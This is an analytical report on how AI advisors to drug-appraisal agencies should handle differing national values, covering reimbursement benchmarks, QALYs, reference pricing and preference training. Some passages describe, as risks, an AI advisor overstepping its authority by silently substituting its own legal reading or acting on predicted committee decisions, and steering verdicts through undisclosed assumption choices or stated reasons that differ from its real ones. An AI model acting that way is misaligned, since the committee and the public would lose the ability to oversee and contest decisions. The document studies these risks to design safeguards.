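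Models should be able to apply a written rule more easily than they can infer an unwritten one. Seo, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Assessing Eligibility for Anticancer Drug Health Insurance Reimbursement Using Large Language Models*, tested models on South Korea's national rules for which patients can have a cancer drug reimbursed. Deciding whether a patient qualifies is different from deciding whether to fund the drug at all, but the study shows what models can do when they are given the policy.

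The researchers wrote 222 invented cases covering 74 treatments for cervical, uterine and ovarian cancer. The patient was eligible in a third of the cases and ineligible in another third. In the rest, the record lacked information the rules required. For example, one treatment for recurrent cervical cancer is reimbursable as a second line but not as a first, so the right answer is "undeterminable" if the record doesn't give the line of treatment. Six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI received the official guideline and judged each case three times, and the researchers used the majority answer.

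| Type of case | Correct answers, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| **Eligible** | 93% to 99% |
| **Ineligible** | 86% to 97% |
| **Undeterminable** | 45% to 70% |
| **All cases** | 78% to 89% |

Always giving the same answer would have scored only 33%, so these results are much better evidence of competence than the Canadian simulation's 93%. The models could clearly apply most of the rules. Their main weakness was filling gaps in the record. Of 235 errors, 196 (83%) were definite answers to cases that had no definite answer, and nearly all of these were "eligible".

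The structure of the guideline caused many of the errors. Models often overlooked subheadings that limited a treatment to a particular purpose, or a footnote that restricted some drugs to designated hospitals. In uterine cancer, where the rules were most complex, they recognised only 17% of the cases that could not be decided from the information given. Telling them to check each condition step by step made no significant difference. Newer models may do better, but failing to notice missing information would be dangerous in a drug appraisal, where the missing fact could be whether a benefit lasts after treatment stops.

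The clinical experts who checked the cases noticed that some treatments are reimbursed in practice although they do not strictly meet the written criteria. Seo and colleagues marked the answers according to those criteria. A model trained on actual claims would learn the more lenient practice, so it would lose marks on this test even when it correctly predicted the institution's decisions.

### What agencies allow AI to do

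Agencies have so far focused on the use of AI in preparing the evidence that companies send them. NICE's *Use of AI in evidence generation* (2024) sets out what NICE expects when AI helps to generate or report evidence for its evaluations. Canada's Drug Agency's *Position Statement on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adopts all of NICE's positions, with minor additions and changes.

The Canadian statement says that AI should add to human involvement, not replace it. It lists possible uses, such as screening studies, extracting data from them and writing the code for an economic model, but does not endorse them. A company that uses AI must declare it, justify the choice of method, validate the results and take responsibility for everything it submits. If a more familiar or more explainable method would work well, the company should use that as its main approach. The agency considers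 it riskier to use AI to estimate how much better one treatment is than another, and wants companies to check such estimates with other methods. McCool reports in *Canada's Drug Agency issues guidance on AI-generated real-world evidence for HTA* that the agency has also issued guidance on using AI to extract data from unstructured health records, where it again expects human oversight and validation.

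Neither position statement covers an AI system that drafts a committee's recommendation. Canada's Drug Agency says only that it will monitor any future use of AI in its own evaluations and train its staff and committee members. A laboratory within NICE has studied how generative AI could check, rebuild and update economic models, but its reports are advisory and do not override NICE's manual.

Specialists are cautious about going further. *The Future of AI-Enabled Health Technology Assessment*, a project presented in November 2026, found AI promising for preparing companies' dossiers but not yet ready for routine use in assessing evidence. Companies also lack a specific way to challenge AI-generated material before it reaches a committee, according to *Pre-Deliberative Contestability for AI in Health Technology Assessment* (2026). A company that disputed an AI system's cost estimate would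 have to use general procedures, such as the appeal Eisai made over the cost of lecanemab infusions.

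## Should an AI advisor defer to the jurisdiction it serves?

There is a strong case that an AI advisor should defer by default to the jurisdiction it serves, even when its training or other countries' verdicts support a different answer. It is less clear what the advisor should defer to, because a country's laws, its agency's published method, its past verdicts and its officials' current wishes can lead to different decisions.

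### The case for deference

The public that pays for a drug through taxes or premiums also bears the harm of a wrong decision, because when the budget is fixed, some patients lose other care. An AI company and an agency in another country bear none of that loss, so neither has a good claim to decide how much health other patients in England should lose to give people near the end of life three more months.

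People who know all the facts still disagree about such trade-offs. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities*, a case study of a programme to manage waiting times, notes that no overarching theory resolves the conflicts between values in health care. It cites Chris Ham, a health policy scholar, who argues that when there is no right answer, due process is an important justification for a decision.

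The philosopher Iason Gabriel made a related argument about AI in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020). He sees the task as finding principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, rather than identifying the true moral theory and building it into machines. He considers three ways to find such principles: look for values that different traditions already share, such as human rights; ask what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society; or combine people's views through voting or a similar procedure.

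Gabriel was writing about AI systems in general, whose users may share no institutions. A drug agency is an easier case because a legislature has already authorised somebody to settle the disagreement.

### What makes a procedure fair

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin developed accountability for reasonableness, the theory of fair procedure that NICE's earlier statement of principles drew on. The theory's premise, according to *Does accountability for reasonableness work?*, is that people can agree on fair processes more easily than on principles. *Priority setting in developing countries health care institutions*, a study of a Ugandan hospital, explains the theory's four conditions. Each condition would also require something of an agency that used an AI advisor.

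| Condition | What the agency must do | What this would require of an AI draft |
|---|---|---|
| **Relevance** | Rely on evidence and principles that fair-minded people accept as relevant | The reasons in the draft are the ones that produced its verdict |
| **Publicity** | Publish its decisions and the reasons for them | The agency publishes the advisor's instructions and assumptions |
| **Appeals** | Let people challenge a decision, and revise it if they raise good points | Companies and patients can dispute the advisor's estimates |
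| **Enforcement** | Accept voluntary or public regulation that upholds the other conditions | Somebody outside the drafting team checks all of this |

The relevance condition would be the hardest to meet because, as the credit decisions showed, a model's stated reasons can differ from the factors that drive its verdicts.

The theory also has limits. *The ethical canary* points out that people reasonably disagree about what a fair procedure requires, and that critics find the idea of a "relevant" reason too vague to settle much. Agencies also fall short of its conditions. Confidential discounts, for example, are hard to reconcile with the Ugandan study's view that "justice cannot abide secrets where people's well being is concerned".

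The recent rise in NICE's threshold shows that a decision can have authority without clearly meeting all four conditions. An elected government was entitled to raise the threshold, but it did so as part of a trade arrangement, and fair-minded people could dispute whether that is a relevant reason for moving money from some patients to others. An advisor should still apply the new threshold, because voters can hold ministers to account for changing it but can't do the same to an advisor that keeps using the old one.

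### Law, method, past verdicts and current wishes

*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* argues that an AI system can be well aligned with one party and misaligned with another at the same time. This can happen even within one jurisdiction.

Suppose a country's agency has a threshold of £35,000 per QALY. A new drug adds £120,000 to the cost of treating a person with a lifelong disability and extends their life by five years. The agency scores quality of life with this disability at 0.6, so the drug yields 3 QALYs and costs £40,000 per QALY. If the drug gave the same five years to someone in full health, it would yield 5 QALYs and cost £24,000 per QALY.

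| What the advisor defers to | Position in this invented case | Draft verdict |
|---|---|---|
| **Law** | Public bodies may not value extra years of life less because of a disability, so the ratio is £24,000 | Fund |
| **Published method** | The ratio is £40,000, which is above the threshold | Refuse |
| **Past verdicts** | The committee funded three earlier drugs for this disability at about £40,000 and never explained why | Fund |
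| **Officials' current wishes** | The ministry has overspent and wants no new commitments this year | Refuse |

The law should take priority over the agency's method, because the law gives the agency its powers. But an AI advisor may misread a statute and has no authority to settle what it means. The advisor should show the committee both ratios and refer the conflict to the agency's lawyers, rather than quietly replace the agency's method with its own reading of the law.

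If the law allows the agency's method, the committee should use it to decide the case, because the agency adopted it in public and companies and patients had a chance to object. Past decisions can help with questions the method doesn't cover, such as how much innovation should count. In the example, the past decisions contradict the method, so the committee should explain them or stop repeating them.

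It is hard to limit officials' influence over the advisor because they write its instructions. They can properly choose which drug it analyses and set the deadline. If the ministry wants a lower threshold, it can seek one openly through the legal procedure. But if an official instead tells the advisor to draft a refusal, nobody outside the ministry learns of the change or can challenge it.

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) sets out the values Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. It suggests three tests of whether a use of power is legitimate: whether the process is fair, whether the power is subject to checks such as courts, and whether the action is open. The tests were written with much larger abuses in mind, such as coups and election fraud, but a secret instruction to refuse a drug would fail at least the test of openness.

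An agency could write this order of priority into the advisor's job description. *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (Ratto, Moturu and Silver, 2026) proposes defining an AI system's role by its obligations, its authority, the evidence it may use, and when it should defer, challenge or escalate. Here, the advisor would defer on the £35,000 threshold, challenge the unexplained approvals and escalate the conflict with the law.

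### Copying the institution's mistakes

Past verdicts are the most convenient of these sources for training a model, since each comes with a documented case and a clear answer. They are also the most dangerous, because they mix the agency's values with its noise and prejudice. These two kinds of error have different effects on a model trained on them.

Agencies probably depart from their own settled views on about 5% to 11% of drugs. Suppose an agency's settled view is to fund a certain type of drug, and it departs from that view at random 10% of the time. An advisor that copies the closest precedent will draft the wrong verdict 10% of the time. If it follows the majority of three precedents, the error rate falls to 2.8%, and with five it falls to 0.9%.

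So a model can be less noisy than the institution it learns from. In 1970, the psychologist Lewis Goldberg built simple statistical models of clinicians' judgements. The models usually diagnosed patients more accurately than the clinicians did, because they followed each clinician's general policy without the lapses. But this works only with enough similar cases. NICE refuses so few treatments that an advisor may find only one close precedent for a refusal, and that refusal may itself have been a lapse.

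Training a model on more past decisions does not remove the prejudice in them. Suppose committees have for years demanded stronger proof for addiction drugs than for cancer drugs because they partly blame people for their addictions. One such decision might look like chance, but a model would learn a reliable rule from 50, and learning it would raise the model's overall accuracy. A model could likewise learn to discriminate from the German lender's old decisions, which gave weight to sex and foreign-worker status.

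The error can then reinforce itself. *Relative Principals* describes this process in predictive policing, where software uses past arrests to forecast crime. Arrests depend on where police have been active as well as where crime occurs, so the forecasts send more officers to neighbourhoods that were already heavily policed. Those officers make more arrests, which seem to confirm the forecasts. Similarly, if a committee accepted most of its advisor's drafts and the developer then retrained the advisor on the new verdicts, each year's verdicts would appear to support an old bias against addiction drugs.

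This is a good argument against training an advisor to reproduce verdicts, but it mostly doesn't apply to deferring to law and published method. An agency can have the advisor draft from the law and the method, and use past verdicts as a separate check. If the method implies funding an addiction drug at £22,000 per QALY and a model of past verdicts predicts a refusal, the difference may reveal a prejudice, or a value that the agency should declare.

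The remedy has a drawback, because written methods leave gaps and agencies are sometimes more lenient in practice than their rules, as with South Korea's cancer drugs. An advisor that applied the written methods literally could cause patients to lose a treatment they now receive. The agency should therefore review established exceptions before deciding which to drop.

### QALYs and disability

A value may be unjust even if an agency has openly declared it. The invented drug for a lifelong disability illustrates a real dispute. When a drug extends life without improving its quality, an extra year usually yields fewer QALYs for a disabled person than for someone in full health. Disability advocates regard this as discrimination. In 2019 the National Council on Disability, an independent US federal agency, called for a ban on QALYs in Medicare and Medicaid, the main public insurance programmes.

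US authorities have restricted the practice several times:

- In 1992 the federal government rejected Oregon's plan for rationing treatment under Medicaid. The plan drew on the public's ratings of life with various disabilities, which raised concerns under disability law.
- The Affordable Care Act of 2010 barred Medicare from using a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide coverage or payment.
- The 2022 law that lets Medicare negotiate drug prices forbids it to use research in a way that treats extending a disabled, elderly or terminally ill person's life as less valuable.
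- A federal rule issued in 2024 prohibits organisations that receive federal health funding from denying or limiting care on the basis of measures that discount the value of extending disabled people's lives.

Defenders of the QALY reply that it counts a given health gain equally, whoever receives it. It can also favour disabled people, since a drug that raises a patient's quality of life from 0.6 to 0.8 could not produce that gain in a person already in full health.

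Counting every added year as a full year, the obvious alternative, ignores differences in quality of life. If one drug gives patients five more years at a quality of 0.6 and another gives the same patients five more years at 0.9, both score 5, although disabled patients themselves would presumably prefer the second.

People also disagree about whose quality scores to use. Those who live with a disability often rate their quality of life higher than the general public does. If they score it at 0.8 and the public scores it at 0.6, using their score means five more years of life yield 4 QALYs instead of 3, so keeping them alive counts for more. But curing the disability then gains only 0.2 QALYs a year instead of 0.4.

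Reasonable people can therefore accept or reject the QALY, and the two countries have made different choices. An advisor that defers would calculate a cost per QALY for NICE but would not apply a cost-per-QALY threshold for Medicare. A developer that imposed a single answer on both would override a decision that one country had made through its own institutions.

Deference still needs a limit, and the human rights in Gabriel's first approach are a plausible one. If an agency told its advisor to count the lives of an ethnic minority at half value, the advisor should refuse. The QALY is different because it scores states of health rather than groups of people, and the agencies that use it publish their reasons and hear objections. Some critics would say it still crosses the line, and the distinction is harder to defend when a whole group shares a lifelong condition. In those cases, the advisor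 can show the committee the cost-effectiveness ratio with every added year of life counted equally, which takes little work and leaves the decision to the people accountable for it.

### Outdated values and hidden choices

An advisor can also defer to values that the jurisdiction no longer holds. A model trained on NICE's verdicts up to March 2026 would have learned from cases decided under the old threshold and the old quality-of-life scores. An ordinary accuracy test might not reveal the problem, because the new threshold should change few verdicts. A model that ignored it but made no other mistakes should still be right at least 93% of the time.

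The agency can give the advisor the current manual with every case, but it should not assume that the advisor will follow it. It can check by using pairs of cases that differ only in the rules. For example, if one case uses NICE's old normal range and the other uses the new one, the advisor should place a drug at £33,000 per QALY above the old range but within the new one, and a drug at £60,000 above both.

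Deferring on values can also hide the advisor's influence over everything else. For lecanemab, the committee's assumptions produced a cost-effectiveness ratio about three times the company's. An advisor that faithfully applied NICE's threshold could still have determined the draft verdict by choosing between the two sets of assumptions, and the result would have looked like NICE's own policy. If several agencies used the same AI model, they might all make the same choice without knowing it. Askell and colleagues have a similar concern about Claude, which talks with so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same, and could make people's views more alike.

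To limit this influence, an agency can require the advisor to list each assumption the method leaves open and recalculate the ratio under the main alternatives. The committee could also record a provisional verdict on some drugs before it reads the draft. If members then changed their minds mostly in one direction, the agency would know that the advisor was shifting its decisions and could investigate whether the cause was better analysis or an unstated preference.

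### What Anthropic and OpenAI tell their models to do

An agency would probably build its advisor on a general model, which comes with its developer's rules about whom to obey. In Anthropic's terms, the agency would be an "operator" and its staff "users". Askell and colleagues say operators can adjust many of Claude's default behaviours and users can adjust some. An agency could therefore put its legal duties and published method in the operator's instructions, where a single official would find them harder to override.

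On contested political and social topics, Claude is by default even-handed, represents several perspectives where people lack an empirical or moral consensus, and avoids volunteering political opinions. Askell and colleagues recognise that what people consider appropriate may vary across regions and cultures, and say that Claude should generally accommodate operators who want different defaults. So it seems an agency could ask for a draft based on its own values instead of a survey of opinion.

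Claude may voice concerns about a request but should normally respect the decision of the person it is helping. If departing from instructions seems justified, it should prefer raising concerns or declining to continue over more drastic action. It must also weigh equal treatment and the protection of vulnerable groups, which could matter in a dispute over disability. Askell and colleagues admit that their approach is not fully neutral between ethical positions.

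OpenAI revised its equivalent document, the Model Spec, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, says that models need to use good judgement where instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. The Spec also asks models to follow relevant social and professional norms, which for a drug agency could include its manual.

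Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the Spec's warning that a model undermines human agency if it privately decides what someone "really" wants. The model can raise considerations a person may have overlooked, but should not treat its prediction of what that person might eventually decide as a decision already made. By the same reasoning, an advisor that predicts from past verdicts that a committee would refuse a drug has no authority to act as though the committee had refused it.

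Mowshowitz complains that many of the Spec's new examples have obvious answers and so don't show what a model should do in difficult cases. A conflict between an agency's manual and disability law would be a difficult case. Local law also raises a question of transparency. In an earlier version, the *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI promised further transparency when it significantly adapts a model's behaviour because of local laws, but only for its own consumer products. An agency that adapted an advisor to national law would have to publish the changes itself.

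Both companies also keep some limits that no customer can remove. Most of Anthropic's absolute prohibitions concern dangers such as weapons and attacks on infrastructure, so they should rarely affect a drug appraisal. A model's default behaviour, such as how cautiously it treats weak evidence, is more likely to matter. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company is investing in ways for the public to comment on its rules, but commenting does not give a country's patients the power to change them. Anthropic says that some of its specialised models do not fully fit its constitution, so an agency that bought one would need to ask which rules applied.

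## Should an AI advisor average across jurisdictions?

An advisor that defers to its own jurisdiction's values can still learn from other agencies about what a drug does. When several agencies estimate the same quantity, the mean of their estimates is usually more accurate than a typical single estimate. Averaging does not work for thresholds and verdicts, because countries that set different thresholds are not estimating one correct figure.

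### Averaging estimates

Suppose five agencies estimate that a new cancer drug extends life by 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9 months. The mean is 6 months. Some agencies probably guessed too high and others too low, so in the mean their errors partly cancel. If the errors are independent and each has variance σ², then:

variance of the mean of n estimates = σ² ÷ n

The five estimates have a standard deviation of 2 months. Averaging them reduces the typical error from 2 months to 2 ÷ √5, or about 0.9 months.

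But agencies' errors are rarely independent, because most agencies read the same main trial and many start from the same company's economic model. If the company's survival forecast is too optimistic, all five estimates may be too high. Each estimate then contains a shared error and an error of its own, and averaging reduces only the second:

variance of the mean = shared variance + (own variance ÷ n)

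| Typical shared error | Typical error of one estimate | Typical error of the mean of five | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 2.0 months | 0.9 months | 55% |
| **2 months** | 2.8 months | 2.2 months | 23% |
| **4 months** | 4.5 months | 4.1 months | 8% |

Adding more agencies to the average doesn't help much. If their estimates share an error of 2 months, even the mean of a hundred estimates would typically be wrong by about 2 months.

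The five estimates would have the same spread in every row of the table, because a shared error moves them all by the same amount. Close agreement between agencies is therefore weak evidence that they are right. An advisor would have to find out where each estimate came from, especially whether it relied on the company's model. In NICE's early appraisals, companies usually estimated larger health gains than independent academics did, so the shared error probably favours the drug more often than not.

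Averaging can also dilute a correction. If four agencies accept a model that overstates survival by five months and the fifth corrects the error, the mean of the five estimates still overstates survival by four months.

Averaging also requires estimates of the same quantity. A drug's effect on survival should be similar in England and Canada if the patients are similar, but the cost of an infusion depends on local wages, and quality-of-life scores depend on which country's public supplied them. An advisor to NICE could reasonably use an international average for the survival gain and apply English costs, quality scores and thresholds.

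The EU divides the work similarly, by conducting joint clinical assessments and leaving price and reimbursement to each country. This saves effort, but agencies that start from the same assessment will also share its errors, so averaging their later estimates helps less.

### Averaging thresholds and verdicts

Suppose three countries have thresholds of £20,000, £50,000 and £100,000 per QALY. The mean is about £57,000, which none of them chose. An advisor that used the mean would recommend a drug at £55,000 per QALY to all three, although the first two would refuse it under their own thresholds.

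If each threshold reflects the health that other patients lose when a drug is funded, applying the average threshold harms patients in both the strictest and the most generous country. In the first country, other patients would lose 2.75 QALYs for every QALY gained from the drug priced at £55,000 per QALY. In the third, the advisor would reject a drug at £70,000 per QALY, although other patients would lose only 0.7 QALYs for every QALY gained.

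The result also depends on the units. A threshold of £20,000 per QALY is the same as requiring at least 5 QALYs for every £100,000 spent. In those units, the three thresholds are 5, 2 and 1, and their mean is 2.67 QALYs per £100,000, or £37,500 per QALY. A drug at £45,000 per QALY would fail under this average but pass under the average calculated in pounds per QALY, and nothing in the three countries' policies shows which average to use.

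The median avoids this problem because it is £50,000 in either unit. It is also one country's actual policy, but it is still the wrong policy for the other two.

Combining verdicts does reduce noise, so it might seem worth some loss of fit with local values. The earlier estimates allow a rough comparison: agencies probably depart from their own settled views on 5% to 11% of drugs, and two countries that disagree on 40% of drugs have settled views that differ on about 33% to 38%. Imagine that each country's settled view departs from a common international view on a share r of drugs, independently of the others. Then:

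2r(1 − r) = 0.33 to 0.38

This gives an r of roughly 21% to 25%. The majority verdict of many such countries would be close to the common view, so it would contradict any one country's settled view on that share of drugs. An agency that adopted the majority verdict would remove errors on 5% to 11% of its drugs and introduce errors on about twice as many or more.

Some settled differences between agencies come from poor evidence standards or undeclared bias, and in those cases the majority view may be better than the local one. But an advisor that simply follows the majority cannot distinguish these cases from those in which a country has deliberately chosen a different policy.

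### When the majority's reasons contradict its verdict

Averaging can also produce a verdict that does not follow from the reasons for it. For example, three agencies might each fund a drug only if the company has shown a benefit and that benefit, if real, would be worth the price.

| | Benefit shown? | Worth the price? | Fund the drug? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agency A** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Agency B** | Yes | No | No |
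| **Agency C** | No | Yes | No |
| **Majority** | Yes | Yes | No |

Each agency is consistent, but the majority positions conflict. Most agencies accept that the company has shown a benefit, and most accept that the benefit is worth the price, yet most refuse the drug. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit call this the discursive dilemma.

An advisor that combined the verdicts would draft a refusal it could not justify, because no possible ground for refusing has the support of most agencies. If it instead combined the agencies' answers to the two questions, it could give coherent reasons for funding the drug, but only one of the three agencies would fund it.

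The problem does not depend on simple majority voting. In 2002 List and Pettit proved that no procedure for combining judgements on connected questions can meet all of the following conditions:

- It works for every set of consistent individual judgements.
- It gives every participant equal influence.
- It treats every question by the same rule.
- It always produces a complete and consistent set of answers.

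A group can avoid this problem by dropping one of the conditions. For example, it can vote only on the reasons and derive the verdict from them. That rule is sensible for a committee that has agreed to it, but three national agencies have not agreed to one, so the advisor's developer would be choosing the rule for them.

The dilemma need not be rare. If each of three agencies answered yes to each question for 80% of drugs, and all the answers were independent, the dilemma would arise for about 10% of drugs (6 × 0.64 × 0.16 × 0.16). Real agencies share evidence, so their answers are probably correlated, which would usually make the dilemma less common.

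### How preference training averages

A model can average even if nobody asks it to. Developers commonly train language models by having people compare pairs of answers. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer people prefer and gives each answer a single score. The developers then train the language model to produce high-scoring answers. Most reward models use a formula of this kind:

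probability that people prefer A to B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Suppose raters from two countries compare a draft that funds an expensive cancer drug with one that refuses it. In the first country 90% of raters prefer to fund it, and in the second only 20% do. If 60% of the raters come from the first country, then (0.6 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.2) = 62% of all raters prefer funding, and the funding draft scores higher by about 0.49, the natural log of the odds (0.62/0.38). If only 30% come from the first country, 41% of all raters prefer funding and the refusal scores higher.

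Unless the training data show which country each draft is for, the language model will learn to favour the same answer for both countries. The raters the developer recruited determine which answer that is, even though the developer never chose a threshold.

*AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this kind of training flattens differences in values, and that a model that maximises average preference "may be well-aligned to no one in particular". It cites research that found ChatGPT had a mixed cultural profile matching no real population. The £57,000 threshold is similar, because no country chose it. Developers can make the problem worse by discarding examples on which raters disagree, since those examples contain the evidence that values differ.

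A single score has another limitation, which Bao and colleagues describe in mathematical terms. If the score is a weighted sum of several values, some compromises can never win, whatever the weights. Imagine three drafts that two agencies each rate out of 10:

| | Agency A's rating | Agency B's rating |
|---|---|---|
| **Draft 1** | 10 | 0 |
| **Draft 2** | 0 | 10 |
| **Draft 3** | 4 | 4 |

With equal weights, drafts 1 and 2 each score 5 and draft 3 scores 4. With any other weights that add up to one, either draft 1 or draft 2 scores more than 5. The system therefore always chooses a draft that one agency rates at zero, even if both agencies could accept draft 3. So averaging preferences does not reliably produce a compromise.

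Bao and colleagues would keep preference training for ordinary requests but have models recognise three situations in which it is unreliable: objectives conflict, people with a legitimate stake disagree, or the model lacks information it needs. When the disagreement is about values, a model could present several positions, adapt to a legitimate context, or refer the question to a process in which the people affected take part. An agency's advisor would adapt by deferring to that agency's jurisdiction.

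Bao and colleagues also tested four models on 91 invented prompts, as a demonstration rather than a benchmark. Only 13.7% of the 364 responses handled the difficulty fully, and 27.2% did so at least partly. The researchers designed both the prompts and the standard, so the exact percentages are weak evidence of how an advisor would handle drug appraisals.

### Borrowing other countries' verdicts and prices

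An agency that consults foreign verdicts has to allow for the circumstances behind them. In earlier work on cancer drugs, Maynou and Cairns found that verdicts were associated with a drug's cost-effectiveness, as well as how common the disease was, whether there was a financial agreement with the company, and the country's socioeconomic characteristics and use of social health insurance. A foreign refusal can alert an agency to a flaw in a trial, but if the agency counts the refusal as a vote, it also lets the other country's circumstances influence its own decision.

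Some governments set drug prices by reference to prices in other countries, a practice known as international reference pricing. The United States has recently adopted a version called most-favoured-nation pricing. *What Trump's Most-Favored-Nation Deal Means for Drug Prices* (Semuels, 2026) cites research showing that Americans pay three to four times as much as people in other countries for the same drugs.

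The policy has gone furthest in Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. By the end of August 2026, 26 companies had agreed to tie their Medicaid prices to those abroad, although the terms are secret. In September, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Announces Lower Drug Prices* (2026) announced such pricing for all 50 state Medicaid programmes.

Medicare, which mainly covers older people, will test a mandatory version called the GLOBE Model. The test will start on 1 January 2027, according to *GLOBE (Global Benchmark for Efficient Drug Pricing) Model*, a summary from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare. Companies will owe Medicare a rebate if the price of certain drugs given in clinics exceeds an international benchmark. The benchmark is based on prices in 19 countries, including Canada, Germany, Japan and the United Kingdom. The test will cover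 about a quarter of patients in traditional Medicare.

The final rule is much narrower than the original proposal, partly because companies with Medicaid deals can get a waiver. Legal 500's *CMS Finalizes The GLOBE Model* (2026) reports that the rule may apply to as few as four manufacturers, and that projected savings over seven years have fallen from $11.9 billion to $440 million, or about $63 million a year. *The Trump administration's shrinking Medicare drug price experiment* (Bettelheim, 2026) puts annual spending on clinic-administered drugs at $81.9 billion, so the savings would be less than 0.1% of that spending.

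A court may stop the test. PhRMA, the drug industry's trade group, sued to block it on 7 October (Grossi, 2026, *PhRMA Sues to Block CMS Most Favored Nation Model for Part B*). A similar plan for Medicare's pharmacy drugs was not yet final at the time.

*MFN Drug Pricing Update* (Gaulkin and Kirschenbaum, 2026) describes how CMS originally proposed to calculate the benchmark. CMS would adjust each country's average price for national income and take the lowest result. A company could also submit its real prices after discounts and calculate their average, weighted by sales volume. CMS would use the higher of the two benchmarks.

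Suppose the adjusted prices in three countries are $1,000, $2,000 and $3,000, and the countries account for 50%, 30% and 20% of sales. The first method gives $1,000. The second gives (0.5 × 1,000) + (0.3 × 2,000) + (0.2 × 3,000) = $1,700, to which CMS would make some small additions. One country determines the result under the first method, while countries that buy more have more influence under the second. Neither method is based on whether those countries' reasons for paying a price would appeal to Americans.

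### Whose values travel with the price

If a company cuts its price to meet NICE's threshold, the lower price partly reflects how much England is willing to pay for a QALY. A benchmark that uses this price brings that judgement into Medicare, which by law cannot use a cost-per-QALY threshold to decide coverage or payment. PIPC (2026), a US coalition that campaigns against QALYs, argued that the proposal appeared to violate this law. Whether it does is uncertain, because Medicare itself would not calculate QALYs or apply a threshold to them.

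CEI, a free-market think tank, objects to letting the country that values a drug least determine its price. The USC Schaeffer Center's *GLOBE Model Comment Letter* (2026), written by a group of health economists, similarly argues that the proposal would hand pricing decisions to foreign governments with different values. It recommends that the United States create its own independent assessment institute and give much more weight to severe disease. This would be a form of deference to American values instead of an international benchmark.

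These critics are right that a country's prices reflect its values, but a low price may also reflect a strong bargaining position or a small budget. The visible price can also be misleading. The USC Schaeffer Center economists note that the United Kingdom, Italy and Spain require companies to pay back money when drug spending exceeds an agreed limit, and give the UK rate for 2025 as 22.5%. At that rate, a company would keep £77.50 from a £100 sale. A benchmark that missed the repayment would overstate what the country was willing to pay.

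Basing prices on those in other countries also changes the prices there. Researchers interviewed by Semuels expect companies to raise prices abroad or delay launches there, so that low foreign prices do not reduce what they earn in America. Reference pricing by European governments led companies to delay launching drugs in some lower-income countries, where the patients who waited had no say in the policy.

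The United States has also influenced the UK, which raised NICE's threshold under an arrangement between the two countries. English prices that enter an American benchmark may therefore partly reflect American pressure.

AI advisors that averaged across countries could create a similar loop. If three countries followed an advisor that used £57,000, a new advisor trained on their decisions would learn that figure as if the countries had agreed on it.

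A government can still lawfully decide to use foreign prices. If the courts uphold GLOBE, an advisor to Medicare should apply GLOBE's benchmark, because the advisor's own jurisdiction has adopted it.

### Averaging as a hedge

The best defence of averaging is that a country's values might be mistaken. Suppose an agency gives no extra weight to severe disease, while most other countries have debated the question and decided to give some. Their decisions are a reason for the agency to doubt its own view.

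Philosophers call this kind of doubt moral uncertainty. In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord argue that when people can compare what is at stake on different moral views, they should weigh each view by how likely it is to be right. Suppose funding a drug gives severely ill patients 3 QALYs but means other patients lose 4.

| | All QALYs count equally | QALYs in severe disease count double |
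|---|---|---|
| **Gain to patients on the drug** | 3 | 6 |
| **Loss to other patients** | 4 | 4 |
| **Net result** | −1 | +2 |

If the agency thinks the first view is 60% likely to be right and the second 40%, the expected result is (0.6 × −1) + (0.4 × 2) = +0.2, so it should fund the drug. A probability-weighted vote between the two views would lead to a refusal. Hedging differs from counting verdicts because it also depends on how much is at stake on each view.

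This advantage depends on a common scale. We could equally express the second view by counting QALYs in severe disease once and all others half. It would still favour severe disease by two to one, but the net result would be 3 − 2 = +1. The expected result is then (0.6 × −1) + (0.4 × 1) = −0.2, so the agency should refuse the drug. The same moral views with the same probabilities lead to opposite verdicts, and the evidence about the drug cannot show which scale is right.

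Other countries' verdicts are also weaker moral evidence than their number suggests. Most of the countries in GLOBE's benchmark are rich, and agencies borrow methods from one another, so they may share moral errors just as they share errors about survival. Averaging also requires someone to decide whether each country counts equally or in proportion to its population, and whether countries without a formal assessment agency count at all.

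If every country used the same averaging advisor, their policies would become more alike, and a mistake that might otherwise have been limited to some countries could affect all of them. Countries would also have fewer alternative policies to learn from.

An agency that doubts its own values can hedge without leaving the choice to an advisor. It could consult the public on a modest severity weight, adopt it for three years and then review it. The weight might be close to the international average, but the agency would have chosen it openly and patients could challenge it.

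## Should an AI advisor flag the disagreement?

An advisor that applies its own jurisdiction's values still has to decide what to tell the committee about other countries. "Three of five agencies refused this drug" may be accurate, but it doesn't tell the committee whether those agencies found a flaw in the trial or simply have lower thresholds. A useful flag contains four things:

- the advisor's estimate and its uncertainty
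- the declared value or evidence standard that would reverse the verdict
- the agencies on each side, with their reasons
- whatever remains unexplained

### A flag for an invented drug

Suppose a new drug for a lung disease adds £54,000 to the cost of each patient's care. Its trial showed better lung function but was too short to measure survival. Each patient gains 1.7 QALYs if better lung function extends life and 0.7 if it doesn't. Agency A, which the advisor serves, has a threshold of £35,000 per QALY and gives this disease a severity weight of 1.2. Five other agencies have already judged the drug. The advisor could write:

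| Part of the flag | Text |
|---|---|
| **Draft verdict** | Fund. The ratio is £30,000 per QALY after the severity weight, below the threshold of £35,000. |
| **Estimate and uncertainty** | The expected gain is 1.5 QALYs. There is an 80% chance that better lung function extends life and a 20% chance that it does not. |
| **What would reverse the verdict** | Removing the severity weight, which would raise the ratio to £36,000, or putting the chance of longer life below about 59%. |
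| **Agencies that funded the drug** | B has a threshold of £50,000. C has a threshold of £30,000 and a severity weight of 1.5. |
| **Agencies that refused it** | D has a threshold of £30,000 and no severity weight. E has a threshold of £40,000 and counts no survival gain until a trial shows one. |
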